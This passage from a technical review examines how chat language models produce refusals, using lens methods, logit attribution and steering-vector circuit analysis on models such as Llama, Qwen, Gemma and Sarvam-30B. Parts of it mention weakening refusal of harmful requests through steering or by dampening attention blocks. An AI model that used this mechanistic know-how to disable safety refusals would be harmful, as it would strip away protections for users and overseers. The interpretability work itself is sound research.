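"Sorry" first reached first place at block 22 or 23 in all 17 answers. The boundary token was less regular. In nine of the ten answers that Howard and colleagues plot in detail, it first reached the top between blocks 19 and 27. The final count of 15 is slightly odd, because the model wrote these answers by always choosing the highest-scoring token, so the last readout should match the text in all 17. A small difference in settings between generating the text and reading it back could explain the other two.

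Both words reach first place only after about two thirds of the network, and usually later. Howard and colleagues warn that this does not show where the model decides to refuse. One reason is that the model has already written much of the refusal by then. When it computes "sorry", it has already written "I'm", and when it computes the boundary token, it has written "I'm sorry, but I". Few continuations other than "can't" or "cannot" would make sense there, even for a model that could not detect harm.

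The trace also has no comparison with answers to harmless prompts. Block 22 may be where Qwen2.5-7B's next-word predictions usually settle, whether or not the words belong to a refusal. Running the same trace on ordinary answers would test this.

The model holds information about the request long before refusal words appear. In a separate test, Howard and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the state at the last prompt token to sort harmful requests into ten categories. The average AUROC was 0.903 at the first block, block 0, and reached 0.937 at block 22, compared with 0.497 when they shuffled the labels. The topic of a request is probably easy to recover from its words, so the score at block 0 is weak evidence about refusal. But it shows that a state can contain considerable information about harm at a depth where the logit lens gives no refusal word.

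### Reasoning models that begin with "Okay"

In some models, refusal words become less likely in the late layers even when the model then refuses. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama and Qwen models trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1. These models began most of their responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal.

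Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the ranks of "Okay" and "Alright" with those of "I" and "Sorry" across layers, separately for responses that ended in a refusal and responses that ended in harmful content. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top in the deep layers while "I" and "Sorry" fell. At layer 30, "okay" and "Okay" each had a probability of 0.31. At layer 32, "Okay" had 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, and the probability of "I" rounded to zero.

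They conclude that the deep layers override the model's safety representations until the reasoning is under way. At least part of the result has a plainer explanation. These models write their reasoning first, so the token at this position begins the reasoning, not the answer. If reasoning nearly always starts with "Okay", the late layers have to promote "Okay" whatever the model does later. The opening words of a refusal would normally appear only at the start of the answer.

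Their attribution results fit this explanation. They estimated how much each token of the request contributed to the preference for "Okay" over "Sorry". The most influential instruction or formatting token, such as "Write" or a line break, had 3.3 to 3.5 times the influence of the most influential harmful word. In an ordinary chat model, where they measured the preference for "Sorry" over "Okay", the ratio was 1.9 to 2.2.

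Format may not explain everything. At this first token, the reasoning models' states also contained less of the refusal signal than those of matching chat models, and the gap widened sharply in two of the three pairs. But in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, so some of the drop seems to accompany the start of reasoning in general.

### The tuned lens

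The logit lens decodes every layer's state as if the model stored information there the same way as in the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. The statistical structure of the states drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. Applying the final normalization and unembedding to an earlier state may therefore give a poor prediction even when that state contains good information about the next token.

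In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older language models, the logit lens often gave the current input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. It was also biased towards some words regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias that large in the lens, a refusal word could look likely or unlikely in an intermediate layer for reasons unrelated to the request.

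The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\phi(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ represents what the remaining layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens, where $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix, and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. It minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. The lens is therefore trained to match the model's output even where that output is wrong.

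The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the models tested. Belrose and colleagues also tested two tuned lenses on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of the base model LLaMA 13B, using conversations about helpfulness and harm. The lens trained on LLaMA worked about as well as the one trained on Vicuna itself. This suggests that chat training does not greatly change the coordinates in which a model stores its predictions.

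### Refusal under the tuned lens

Epifantsev and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using each model's usual refusal openers ("I" for Llama, "I" or "As" for Qwen). They asked each question both as an open question and as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with a single letter.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the refusal direction | layer 11 | layer 16 |
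| Refusal opener grows more likely (open questions) | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |
| Answer letter emerges (multiple choice) | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |

On open questions, the opener's probability rose gradually, and it rose further for questions the model usually refused than for those it never refused. This comparison makes the trace more informative than the one from Qwen2.5-7B, because a general bias in the lens toward "I" would have affected both groups.

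In both models, the rise under the tuned lens starts at the layer where the refusal direction is strongest. One would expect this even if the model had not yet begun to turn the signal into words, because the lens's translation matrix learns whatever linear relation best predicts the final output. If a large amount of the refusal direction at layer 11 usually leads to "I" at the output, the matrix can learn to convert one into the other, even though the model itself does this in later blocks. An early rise therefore shows that the coming refusal is predictable from the state, but not that the state already points at the word.

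Gurnee and colleagues, who proposed another kind of lens in 2026, make a similar objection. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they argue that the tuned lens learns correlations rather than causes. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, it tends to skip the step and show the final answer. For refusal, the skipped step might be the stage when the model has recognized harm but not yet chosen any words. The gradual rise in Llama-3.1-8B and the late jump of "sorry" in Qwen2.5-7B are therefore compatible, although differences in model and token position also account for some of the contrast.

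In the multiple-choice format, by contrast, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply over three or four middle layers, while that of the refusal opener stayed near zero at every depth. The curves looked the same for questions the model usually refused in the open format and for those it never refused. Consistent with the lens readings, the model almost always answered with a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the instruction to reply with a letter mattered most. This case resembles the reasoning models, because in both the required format largely fixes the first token and a refusal opener has little chance of appearing there.

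Part of the flat line may come from the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format, and the correct output for the multiple-choice prompts was nearly always a letter. Training on those prompts did little to make the lens assign probability to "I" at any layer. A single lens trained on both formats would be a fairer test of whether refusal words appear briefly before the letter replaces them.

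At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the state's cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 on open questions that the model usually refused, but only about 0.035 on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless requests gave about 0.03. The refusal signal was therefore weaker before the answer letter emerged. This measurement doesn't use a lens, so it is some independent evidence against the idea that the letter merely outscored "I" at the end. In Qwen3-8B the difference had the same sign but was close to zero, and the comparison included only 67 refused questions.

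### Words as a measure of refusal

All these traces depend on which words the researcher follows. Tracing "I" misses refusals that open with "Sorry", and tracing "sorry" misses refusals that don't include an apology. Larger word lists avoid this problem but mix refusal with related ideas. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) counts words from a fixed list among the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. Its safety category covers refusal, risk and illegality, so a high count may mean that the model has detected danger without preparing to refuse.

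They controlled more carefully for the effect of alarming words in the request. Their harmless comparison prompts sound alarming but ask for nothing harmful, so if the count is high only on harmful prompts, isolated words are unlikely to be the cause. They also read the model's state before it had written anything, so the opening words of a response could not influence the result.

Prosvirnin and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, the method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the learned translation with an estimate of what the model's own later layers do to a small change in the state:

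$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\phi(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how much the final state at position $t'$ changes when the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly. The average covers many prompts and both the current and later positions. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, meaning later layers pass every change through unaltered.

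The Jacobian lens includes later positions, so it gives words that the model might produce at some point, not only the next word. This could make it more useful for reasoning models, which may start with "Okay" and refuse much later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it surfaced concepts in the middle layers that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. But its readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, and in the final few layers they switched to the predicted next token. It also covers only single-token words, so it has no entry for a phrase such as "I cannot".

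### Whether later blocks use the decoded words

A lens can decode a word from part of the state that later blocks don't use. For the same reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probes as mechanistic evidence without a causal intervention. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output and removed them from the model's own state. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the tuned lens relies in part on information that the model uses, at least on the general text they tested.

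The Jacobian lens comes closer to measuring how later layers use the signal, since it is built from the model's own derivatives. But it averages over ordinary text and describes only the effects of small changes. If a late block responds to the refusal signal only above some threshold, or only when the request is harmful, the lens could miss the response.

Refusal words can also become more likely in the middle of the network without reaching the output, as they did when Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to Sarvam-30B.

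## Which late blocks raise the score of refusal words

A lens gives a running total after each layer, so a late rise in the score of "I" could come from one block or from many. Direct logit attribution divides the final score among the blocks. Researchers using this or similar methods mostly find that MLP blocks near the end of the network raise the score of refusal words. Attention blocks in the same models add little on balance, and in two large models some of them lower the score.

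### Splitting the score by block

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the final state at the answer onset is a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_k b_k .$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, the vector that stands for the current token before any layer has run, and $b_k$ is the output of block $k$, whether attention or MLP. A score made of plain logits measures this sum along a single direction. For Tan's refusal score, take the unembedding row for "I", subtract the average row of all other tokens, and multiply each coordinate by the learned gain of the final normalization. Calling the result $u$, the score is

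$$s = \frac{u\cdot x_L}{\sigma} = \frac{u\cdot x_0}{\sigma} + \sum_k \frac{u\cdot b_k}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the normalization's divisor, as before. Each term $u\cdot b_k/\sigma$ is the direct contribution of one block. Some older models use a normalization that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but that step is linear and can go into $u$.

The contributions add up exactly to the model's score if $\sigma$ comes from the same run. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, checked this in Qwen3-4B. The sum of the contributions differed from the model's output by 0.045 on average, probably because of rounding.

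It is tempting to read a contribution as the amount the score would lose without the block. But taking a block's output out of the final state also changes $\sigma$, which rescales everything that remains. The loss is

$$s(x_L) - s(x_L - b_k),$$

and it can be quite different from $u\cdot b_k/\sigma$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The average gap between them was 49% of the average size of the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to work without normalization, the gap disappeared.

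### An example with three blocks

Suppose a model has only three blocks, its embedding contributes nothing, and $\sigma$ is 2 for both a harmful and a harmless request. The table shows each block's raw alignment with $u$ divided by 2. The totals match the scores Tan measured in Gemma 2B, but the other numbers are invented.

| Block | Harmless request | Harmful request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
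| Early | 24 / 2 = 12 | 24 / 2 = 12 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 / 2 = 4 | 10 / 2 = 5 | 1 |
| Late | 4 / 2 = 2 | 16 / 2 = 8 | 6 |
| Score | 18 | 25 | 7 |

The late block supplies 6 points of the 7-point difference in score between the harmful request and the request the model answers normally. The early block makes the largest contribution on the harmful request, 12 of the 25 points, but it contributes the same 12 points when the model is about to answer normally, so it cannot explain why the model refuses only one of the requests.

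The example also shows the effect of $\sigma$. Removing the late block's output from the final state on the harmful request leaves 34 of the original 50 raw points. With $\sigma$ fixed at 2, the score falls by 8 to 17. If the shorter state has a $\sigma$ of 1.7, the score falls by only 5 to 20.

### Tan's grammatical effect

Tan projected Gemma 2B's accumulated residual stream at each layer onto the direction for "I", and most of the refusal score seemed to come from the early layers. Tan considers this an illusion, because the model raises the score of "I", a common sentence opening, whether or not it will refuse. Tan calls this general rise the grammatical effect and the extra rise on harmful requests the refusal effect.

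Subtracting the harmless curve from the harmful one removes most of the grammatical effect, because Tan's paired instructions have the same grammar. The remaining difference rises after layer 12, once the gap in the refusal direction has stopped widening, which fits the three-stage account.

The subtraction cancels only what the two requests have in common. If the harmful requests were commands and the harmless ones were questions, even a model that never refused might begin its replies to the two groups with different words, and the result of the subtraction would include that difference too. Tan's pairs avoid this problem, but there are only a few.

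Splitting the score further gave a less tidy result. Many blocks in Gemma 2B contributed to the direction for "I", but the MLP block in layer 14 worked against it. Attention blocks appeared to contribute a lot, yet Tan could replace the outputs of every attention block in the last six layers without destroying refusal. Tan found this confusing and concluded that this part of the model probably has no clean circuit.

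### Measuring what each block adds

Weng and colleagues studied the same question in far more models. Their Refusal Evidence Score, $\mathrm{RES}(h)$, is their log-sum-exp score comparing refusal words with compliance words, computed from any intermediate state $h$ as in the logit lens. Each list has eight tokens. The refusal list includes "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step".

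Because of the logarithms, this score does not split into a sum over blocks. Weng and colleagues therefore measure it just before and just after each block and take the change, which they call the Refusal Writing Score:

$$\mathrm{RWS}^{A}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell), \qquad \mathrm{RWS}^{M}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \mathrm{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell).$$

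The superscripts stand for attention and MLP. Finally, they subtract the average over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones, which removes the grammatical effect just as Tan's subtraction does:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{U}_\ell = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}^{U}_{\ell,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}^{U}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}, \qquad U\in\{A,M\}.$$

The requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording.

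Each block starts from the state the previous one left, so the changes in refusal score add up across blocks. In a chat model, the answer onset is at the same template token for every request, so harmful and harmless runs start from the same embedding. The sum of $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ over all blocks is therefore the difference in final refusal score between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, MLP blocks contribute 12.32 to this difference and attention blocks contribute −0.05.

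A single block's writing score can differ considerably from its direct contribution, because the writing score normalizes the state again at each step. In the three-block example, suppose $\sigma$ is 1.6 after the middle block. The late block then raises the harmful score by 3.75, from 34 / 1.6 = 21.25 to 25, and lowers the harmless score by 2, from 32 / 1.6 = 20 to 18. Its direct contributions were 8 for harmful and 2 for harmless. The difference between harmful and harmless is 5.75 by writing score and 6 by direct contribution, so in this example the choice of method affects the difference much less than it affects the separate figures.

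### Refusal writing before and after chat training

Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with the chat models built from them, across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 18 chat models, MLP blocks made a larger net contribution to the score of refusal words than attention blocks did. Chat training increased the MLP contribution in all 18 pairs and the attention contribution in 12.

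| Measure | MLP, base | MLP, chat | Attention, base | Attention, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Specificity to refusal words | 1.10 | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive writing in the final quarter of layers | 23.01% | 63.86% | not given | not given |

Cancellation is the total of the negative $\Delta\mathrm{RWS}$ values divided by the total of the positive ones, ignoring signs:

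$$C^{U} = \frac{\sum_\ell \max(-\Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{U}_\ell,\,0)}{\sum_\ell \max(\Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{U}_\ell,\,0)}.$$

In the base models, MLP blocks in some layers undid 78% of what MLP blocks in other layers wrote, compared with 32% in the chat models. For attention blocks, the ratio of negative to positive writing typically stays above 1 even after chat training. This may explain Tan's puzzle, because Tan replaced the whole group of attention blocks at once, and individual blocks can make large contributions to "I" while the group contributes almost nothing.

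Specificity tests whether the blocks favour refusal words or write more strongly in every direction. Weng and colleagues built 16 control vocabularies of the same size from other tokens, and matched half of these vocabularies to the originals by the length of their unembedding rows. They then divided the positive writing for the refusal lists by the median for the controls. The MLP ratio was 1.10 in base models, which means almost no preference for refusal words, and 4.20 in chat models, which is a clear preference. But most tokens in a vocabulary of over 100,000 could never begin an answer, so a late block that only helps choose how an answer begins would also favour refusal words over random tokens. Control lists made of common sentence openings would have been a harder test.

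The share in the final quarter of layers is the best evidence that the writing happens late. In a base model, that quarter contributes 23% of the positive MLP writing, about what an even spread over the layers would give. After chat training, it contributes nearly two thirds. Part of this may come from the lens, which can decode states before the last layer inaccurately. Refusal evidence could then seem to appear all at once when the final blocks put it into a form the lens can decode. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it decodes only parts of the final state.

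In some tasks, late attention contributes more to the answer's score than late MLP blocks do. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Qwen3-4B had to choose between two labels it had seen in the prompt. Attention in the last 15 layers contributed 0.80 to the difference between the correct label's score and the other's, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11. That task consists largely of copying a word from earlier in the text, which only attention can do. A refusal opener usually isn't in the request, so the model has to get it from its weights, and MLP blocks are a natural place to store it.

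### Other word lists and identical prompts

A hand-picked word list could favour one kind of block, so Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis on three chat models with three other ways of scoring refusal. One uses only "I" as the refusal word. The other two use a separate set of prompts to choose the three or eight tokens that best distinguish each model's refusals from its other answers, and the same number of tokens for compliance. With the original lists, this makes 12 combinations of model and score. MLP blocks contributed more to the score in 11 of them, and the largest single MLP contribution was in the final layer in 11.

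With "I" alone, MLP blocks contributed 11.1 and attention 3.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-14B, MLP blocks contributed 19.6 and attention −2.2. The exception was Qwen3-8B with its eight-token list, where attention contributed slightly more than MLP blocks, 7.7 to 7.2. That list contains words such as "illegal", "instructions" and "request", which tend to come after the opener and relate more to the request. Attention brings in information about the request, so its measured contribution may be higher with a list of this kind.

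The comparison with base models has a more serious weakness. Weng and colleagues gave the chat models their usual template and measured at the answer onset, but measured the base models at the last token of a plain prompt, so some of the change after training could come from the template. To check this, they gave both models in each of six base-chat pairs the same text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the colon.

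Net MLP writing was still higher after chat training in all six pairs, but the increase varied widely. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen3.5-9B. The shift towards late layers mostly disappeared. The share from the final quarter of layers rose from 21% to 61% in Gemma-3-12B and slightly in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell in the other four pairs, including from 25% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

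Chat training thus seems to make MLP blocks write more refusal under either format, but the jump from 23% to 64% depends at least partly on the chat template. The template result is the relevant one for refusals in ordinary use, because chat models nearly always run with the template, but it is weaker evidence that training moves refusal writing to the end of the network in general.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, also found an important group of MLP outputs in the final layer. They used gradients to trace which MLP output channels mattered most for the difference between a harmful request followed by a refusal phrase and the same request followed by a compliant phrase. The selected channels clustered in the early layers and the final layer, with few in between. The early cluster is hard to interpret because the two inputs contain different words, so early layers would differ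 even if they played no part in refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues also measured after the opening phrase, so their result concerns how a refusal continues more than how it begins.

### Blocks that raise and lower refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan looked for the late blocks that write refusals in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, most layers replace the single MLP block with smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Sarvam-30B has 128 experts in each of these layers and uses six per token, plus a shared expert that runs on every token.

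They used two methods on requests the model refused. One was direct logit attribution. The other, gradient-times-activation, asks how fast the score changes as a block's output grows:

$$G_k = b_k\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial b_k}.$$

The gradient $\partial s/\partial b_k$ covers every path from the block to the score. If $b_k$ causes a later block to write more refusal, $G_k$ includes that effect, but the direct contribution does not.

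| Block in Sarvam-30B | Direct contribution | Gradient-times-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, layer 17 | −3.0 | near 0 |
| Attention, layer 18 (last) | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| Experts, layer 18 (last) | +2.5 | +9.5 |

The last layer's experts raise the refusal score and its attention block lowers it, according to both methods. Kompella and Mahajan call the experts a writer and the attention block an opposer. The shared expert accounted for much of the writer's effect, along with a few experts in layers 15 and 16. The methods give conflicting results for layer 17, where Kompella and Mahajan rely on the gradient because large direct contributions near the output partly cancel one another.

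They averaged over refused requests without subtracting harmless ones, so, as Tan warns, some of the +9.5 could be a general push towards the way this model begins its answers. In a separate experiment, weakening the last attention block made the model refuse more harmful requests, which is more direct evidence for the opposer.

The two effects are also nearly equal in size partly for a mathematical reason. The final normalization ignores the length of the state, so making the whole state 1% longer leaves the score unchanged. The last expert block also reads its input through a normalization, so its output stays the same when that input grows. If the block's output has a value of +9.5, everything that entered the block must therefore have a combined value of −9.5. Kompella and Mahajan discovered that nearly all of this opposing value, −8.9, comes from a single attention block instead of being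 spread over the earlier layers.

### An opposing block that direct attribution misses

The second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, shows a similar pattern. The gradient method shows an expert block in layer 47, the last layer, raising the refusal score by 10.2 and an attention block in layer 40 lowering it by the same amount. Direct attribution assigns attention almost no contribution, so a researcher using only that method would conclude that attention plays no part.

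The attention block in layer 40 most likely works through other blocks. It may write a vector that is nearly orthogonal to the rows for "I" and every other refusal word, so its direct contribution is close to zero. If expert blocks in the seven layers that follow read this vector and write less refusal as a result, the gradient captures that reduction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes this as the most serious blind spot of direct attribution for early attention heads, since an MLP can turn a vector that favours no relevant word into one that does.

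Later blocks cannot explain the gap between +2.5 and +9.5 for the last experts in Sarvam-30B, because no block comes after them. What remains is the final normalization, and perhaps differences in how Kompella and Mahajan set up the two calculations. For the last block, with direct contribution $D$, the gradient method gives

$$G = D - s\,\frac{x_L\cdot b}{\lVert x_L\rVert^2}.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the contribution that the block loses by making the state longer. In the three-block example, suppose the fraction is 0.2 for the late block on the harmful request. Then $G$ is 8 − 25 × 0.2 = 3, which measures how the score changes if the block's output grows slightly. Removing that output from the final state lowered the score by 5 points, and the block's direct contribution, the part of the existing total it supplies, was 8. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different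 things. When $s$ is negative, as a single token's logit can be, the correction has the opposite sign and $G$ can be larger than $D$.

The correction can be large. *READ* (2026), which traces the decisions of video classifiers, found that between 32% and 44% of the direction used to read off a class only rescaled the state. Plain direct attribution counts that part even though it has no effect on the output.

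### Errors in the gradient method

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but blocks change the residual stream by large amounts. In the video models in *READ*, the median block moved it by about 24% of its length. Like the Jacobian lens, the gradient method can therefore miss a response that appears only when the change exceeds a threshold. *READ* reduces this error by averaging the gradient along the path of the change, and Kasliwal and colleagues do something similar.

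The gradient method can also miss a block whose direct effect is nearly cancelled by its effect through later blocks. *AtP* (2024), which tests fast ways of finding important components, reports such cases. Two of the worst misses had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Small errors in estimating either effect can then outweigh the total. For refusal, this could affect a late attention block that raises the score of "I" directly but reduces how much the next MLP block adds to it.

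Removing normalization doesn't fix these problems. Baroni and colleagues compared a gradient method's estimates with the results of replacing the activations, using versions of GPT-2 Small with and without normalization. The estimates were no more accurate without it, which suggests that most of the error comes from the attention and MLP blocks.

### Credit for words that later blocks erase

A component's measured direct contribution can also be misleading, because later layers may remove its output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six attention heads in the third layer of a small four-layer model removed about 90% of the output of a head in the first layer. Direct attribution still credited the first-layer head with raising the scores of certain words, and gave the third-layer heads a matching negative amount.

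To test whether the head's apparent contribution to those words was meaningful, they chose prompts where the model correctly predicted one of them, such as "bottom" after a phrase about the top or the bottom of a cupboard. They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The head's apparent contribution to "bottom" stayed the same, so it did not depend on the prompt.

Taking the harmful-minus-harmless difference removes this error when a block's contribution is the same for every prompt, because the contribution cancels. It doesn't help if the amount a block writes and the amount a later block erases both depend on whether the request is harmful. The −3.0 from layer 17 of Sarvam-30B could be an example. If the last layer's response offsets most of what the layer 17 experts write, their direct contribution would be large and their total effect close to zero, as Kompella and Mahajan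 found.

### The blocks that supply the signal

Direct attribution also covers only what blocks write at the answer onset. An MLP block that computes the meaning of "bomb" does so at that word's position, and its output there can affect the first word of the answer only through attention. The direct contribution of that output is therefore zero by definition.

The middle-layer blocks that write the refusal direction at the start of the answer get very little direct credit, at least in Gemma 2B, where that direction barely aligns with any token's row. In the three-block example, the middle block accounts for 1 point of the 7-point difference between the two requests, and the late block accounts for the other 6. If those 6 points are the late block's response to a signal from the middle block, removing that signal would eliminate the entire difference.

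## How later attention and MLP blocks pick up an added refusal direction

Attribution can identify the late blocks that raise the score of "I", but it does not show how a refusal signal from the middle of the network reaches them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha added a refusal vector at a middle layer of three chat models and measured which later connections carried its effect. Most of the effect passed through MLP blocks and the value paths of attention heads. Changes in which tokens the heads attended to mattered much less.

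### The added vector

The main vector, $s$, is the usual difference in means, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues chose the layer and template position that worked best on separate prompts: layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then added the vector to the residual stream $x_j$ at that layer,

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha s,$$

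at every token position $j$ in both the prompt and the response. They set $\alpha$ to 1, so the vector kept its natural size.

Adding the vector raised the models' refusal rate on the test set's harmless, everyday instructions from at most 1% to between 97% and 100%, judging by phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers also tested an intervention that weakened refusal of harmful requests, and several of their averages combine the two experiments.

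### Estimating what each connection carries

A block's input is the sum of what earlier blocks wrote, so a researcher can treat each term in the sum as a separate connection and change it alone. An attention head has three kinds of incoming connection, which feed its queries, keys and values. The match between the query at the attending position and the key at each position it could attend to sets the attention score, and the head copies the values. From the steering layer onward, Gemma has 8,790 connections, Llama 124,441 and Qwen 195,865.

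The direct way to test a connection is activation patching. The researcher runs the model without the vector, replaces what passes along that one connection with its value from the steered run, and measures the change in output. This takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients estimates all of them together:

$$I_{u\to v}\approx \left(u_{\text{steered}}-u_{\text{base}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{x+\frac{i-1/2}{T}\alpha s}$$

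The term in brackets is the change that steering causes in the output of block $u$. The gradient measures how strongly the score $m$ responds to the input of block $v$, averaged over $T=10$ steering strengths between zero and full strength. The score is the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token. At the start of the answer, this might be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here".

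Averaging the gradient over doses of the vector reduces the threshold problem that affects a single gradient. Suppose an MLP block doesn't respond to the vector below half a dose, and above that the score rises by 4 points per full dose. A full dose then raises the score by 2 points. The gradient measured without the vector is 0, while the average gradient over ten doses is 2.

Most circuit studies examine one predicted token. Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculation along whole responses, holding the preceding text fixed at each position and skipping positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose the same token. The result covers both how the model starts refusing and how it continues. Steered refusals of harmless prompts contributed about 98 token positions each in Gemma but only about 11 in Llama, so the opening words affect Llama's results much more.

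### A tenth of the connections

To check whether the highest-ranked connections were sufficient, Cheng and colleagues steered the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value. They measured the result with a ratio called faithfulness:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the score when only the selected connections carry the steering effect, $m(M)$ is the score under ordinary steering, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score without steering. If steering moves the score from −4 to 6 and the selected connections alone move it to 4.5, faithfulness is 8.5 / 10 = 0.85.

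That was the researchers' threshold for calling a circuit faithful. Gemma's circuit reached it with 900 connections (10%), Llama's with 13,500 (11%) and Qwen's with 16,100 (8%). The connections left out of a circuit had almost no effect on their own, and random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. The effect is concentrated, but 16,100 connections are too many to describe one by one.

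For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other vectors at the same layers, one to make refusal text likely and the other to make a refusal more likely than a compliant answer. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as the share of the smaller circuit that also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another.

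This helps explain how dissimilar vectors can all produce refusals. But the researchers did not compare these circuits with the circuit of a vector for an unrelated behaviour, so some of the shared connections may belong to a general route from the middle layers to the output that many added vectors would use.

### Few of the strongest connections enter queries or keys

The table shows where the strongest connections for the difference-in-means vector end, covering the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen. Figures in brackets are each destination's share of all connections after the steering layer.

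| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% (46%) | 6% (58%) | 5% (65%) |
| Attention keys | 0% (23%) | 2% (19%) | 1% (16%) |
| Attention values | 16% (23%) | 32% (19%) | 24% (16%) |
| MLP blocks | 50% (7%) | 53% (3%) | 56% (2%) |
| Output logits | 34% (1%) | 8% (0.3%) | 14% (0.3%) |

The fairest comparison is between keys and values, because the same number of connections lead to each. In Llama, 32% of the strongest connections enter values and 2% enter keys. Queries receive 35% of the connections in Llama's full circuit and 37% in Qwen's, but few of these are among the strongest.

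Some of the shortage could come from the method, since gradients tend to underestimate the importance of queries and keys. If one token already receives nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in its score barely changes its weight, and *AtP* reports many missed components of this kind. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes another cause. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each receive half of a head's attention. Lowering either token's score shifts attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Each score looks unimportant when tested alone, even though lowering both would change the output. Averaging over doses helps with the first problem, saturation, but not with the second.

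### What a head copies from the added vector

The way attention heads process the vector gives a more direct reason for the importance of values. Before each attention block, the model normalizes the state at position $j$, multiplying it by $c_j$, the reciprocal of its root-mean-square size, and by a learned gain $\gamma$. With vectors written as rows, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}c_j(x_j\odot\gamma)W_{OV}\;+\;\alpha\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}c_j\Big)(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV},$$

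where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix for the head's value path. Cheng and colleagues call the vector at the end, $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$, the head's steering value vector. Its direction depends only on the added vector and the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

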